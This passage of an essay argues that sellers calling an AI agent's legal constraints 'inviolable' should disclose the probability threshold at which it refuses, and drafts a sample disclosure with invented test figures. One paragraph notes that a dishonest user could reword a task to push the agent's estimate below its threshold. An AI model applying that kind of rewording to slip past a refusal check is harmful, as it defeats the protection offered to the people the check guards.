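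I think the comparison is fair up to a point, but the bank's customers already know that documents can be forged. Few people who buy an AI agent will guess that it refuses only when the probability of illegality reaches a threshold, and fewer still will guess what that threshold is.

The probability threshold also matters, because "inviolable" describes an agent that refuses at a 5% chance of breaking the law and one that refuses only at 95% equally well. Both have constraints that no benefit can override.

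The word is therefore defensible for a fixed rule if the seller states the threshold as prominently as the word itself. It would be false for an agent that weighs risks against benefits, however heavily it counts the risks, unless a cap on benefits keeps it from ever accepting the risks in question. If the threshold is fixed but undisclosed, the seller could defend every word of the advertisement and still mislead most of its readers, which is enough to break the law in the EU and probably in the United States.

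Sellers have a commercial reason to resist disclosing the threshold, since "refuses at 5%" sounds worse than a competitor's "never". A more respectable reason is that a dishonest user who knows the threshold could describe a task in a way that brings the agent's estimate just below it. But such a user could find the threshold anyway by trying different descriptions, and honest customers need the figure to decide how much checking to do themselves.

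An accurate statement for the agent that handles customer records might read as follows. The test figures are invented.

> Before each transfer, our agent estimates the probability that the transfer would break EU data-protection law. If its estimate is 5% or higher, it refuses, whatever the transfer is worth and whoever orders it. It may make transfers it considers less risky, and some of these may be illegal. Its estimates can also be wrong. We tested this version on 30,000 different transfers that independent lawyers had rated at least 5% likely to be illegal. It refused all of them, so we are 95% confident that it would make fewer than one in 10,000 transfers of this kind. We have not tested it on other areas of law.

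The statement is longer than "inviolable", but a seller could put its second and third sentences on the front page and the rest directly below. The seller would also have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model, because the 30,000 refusals are evidence only about the version tested.
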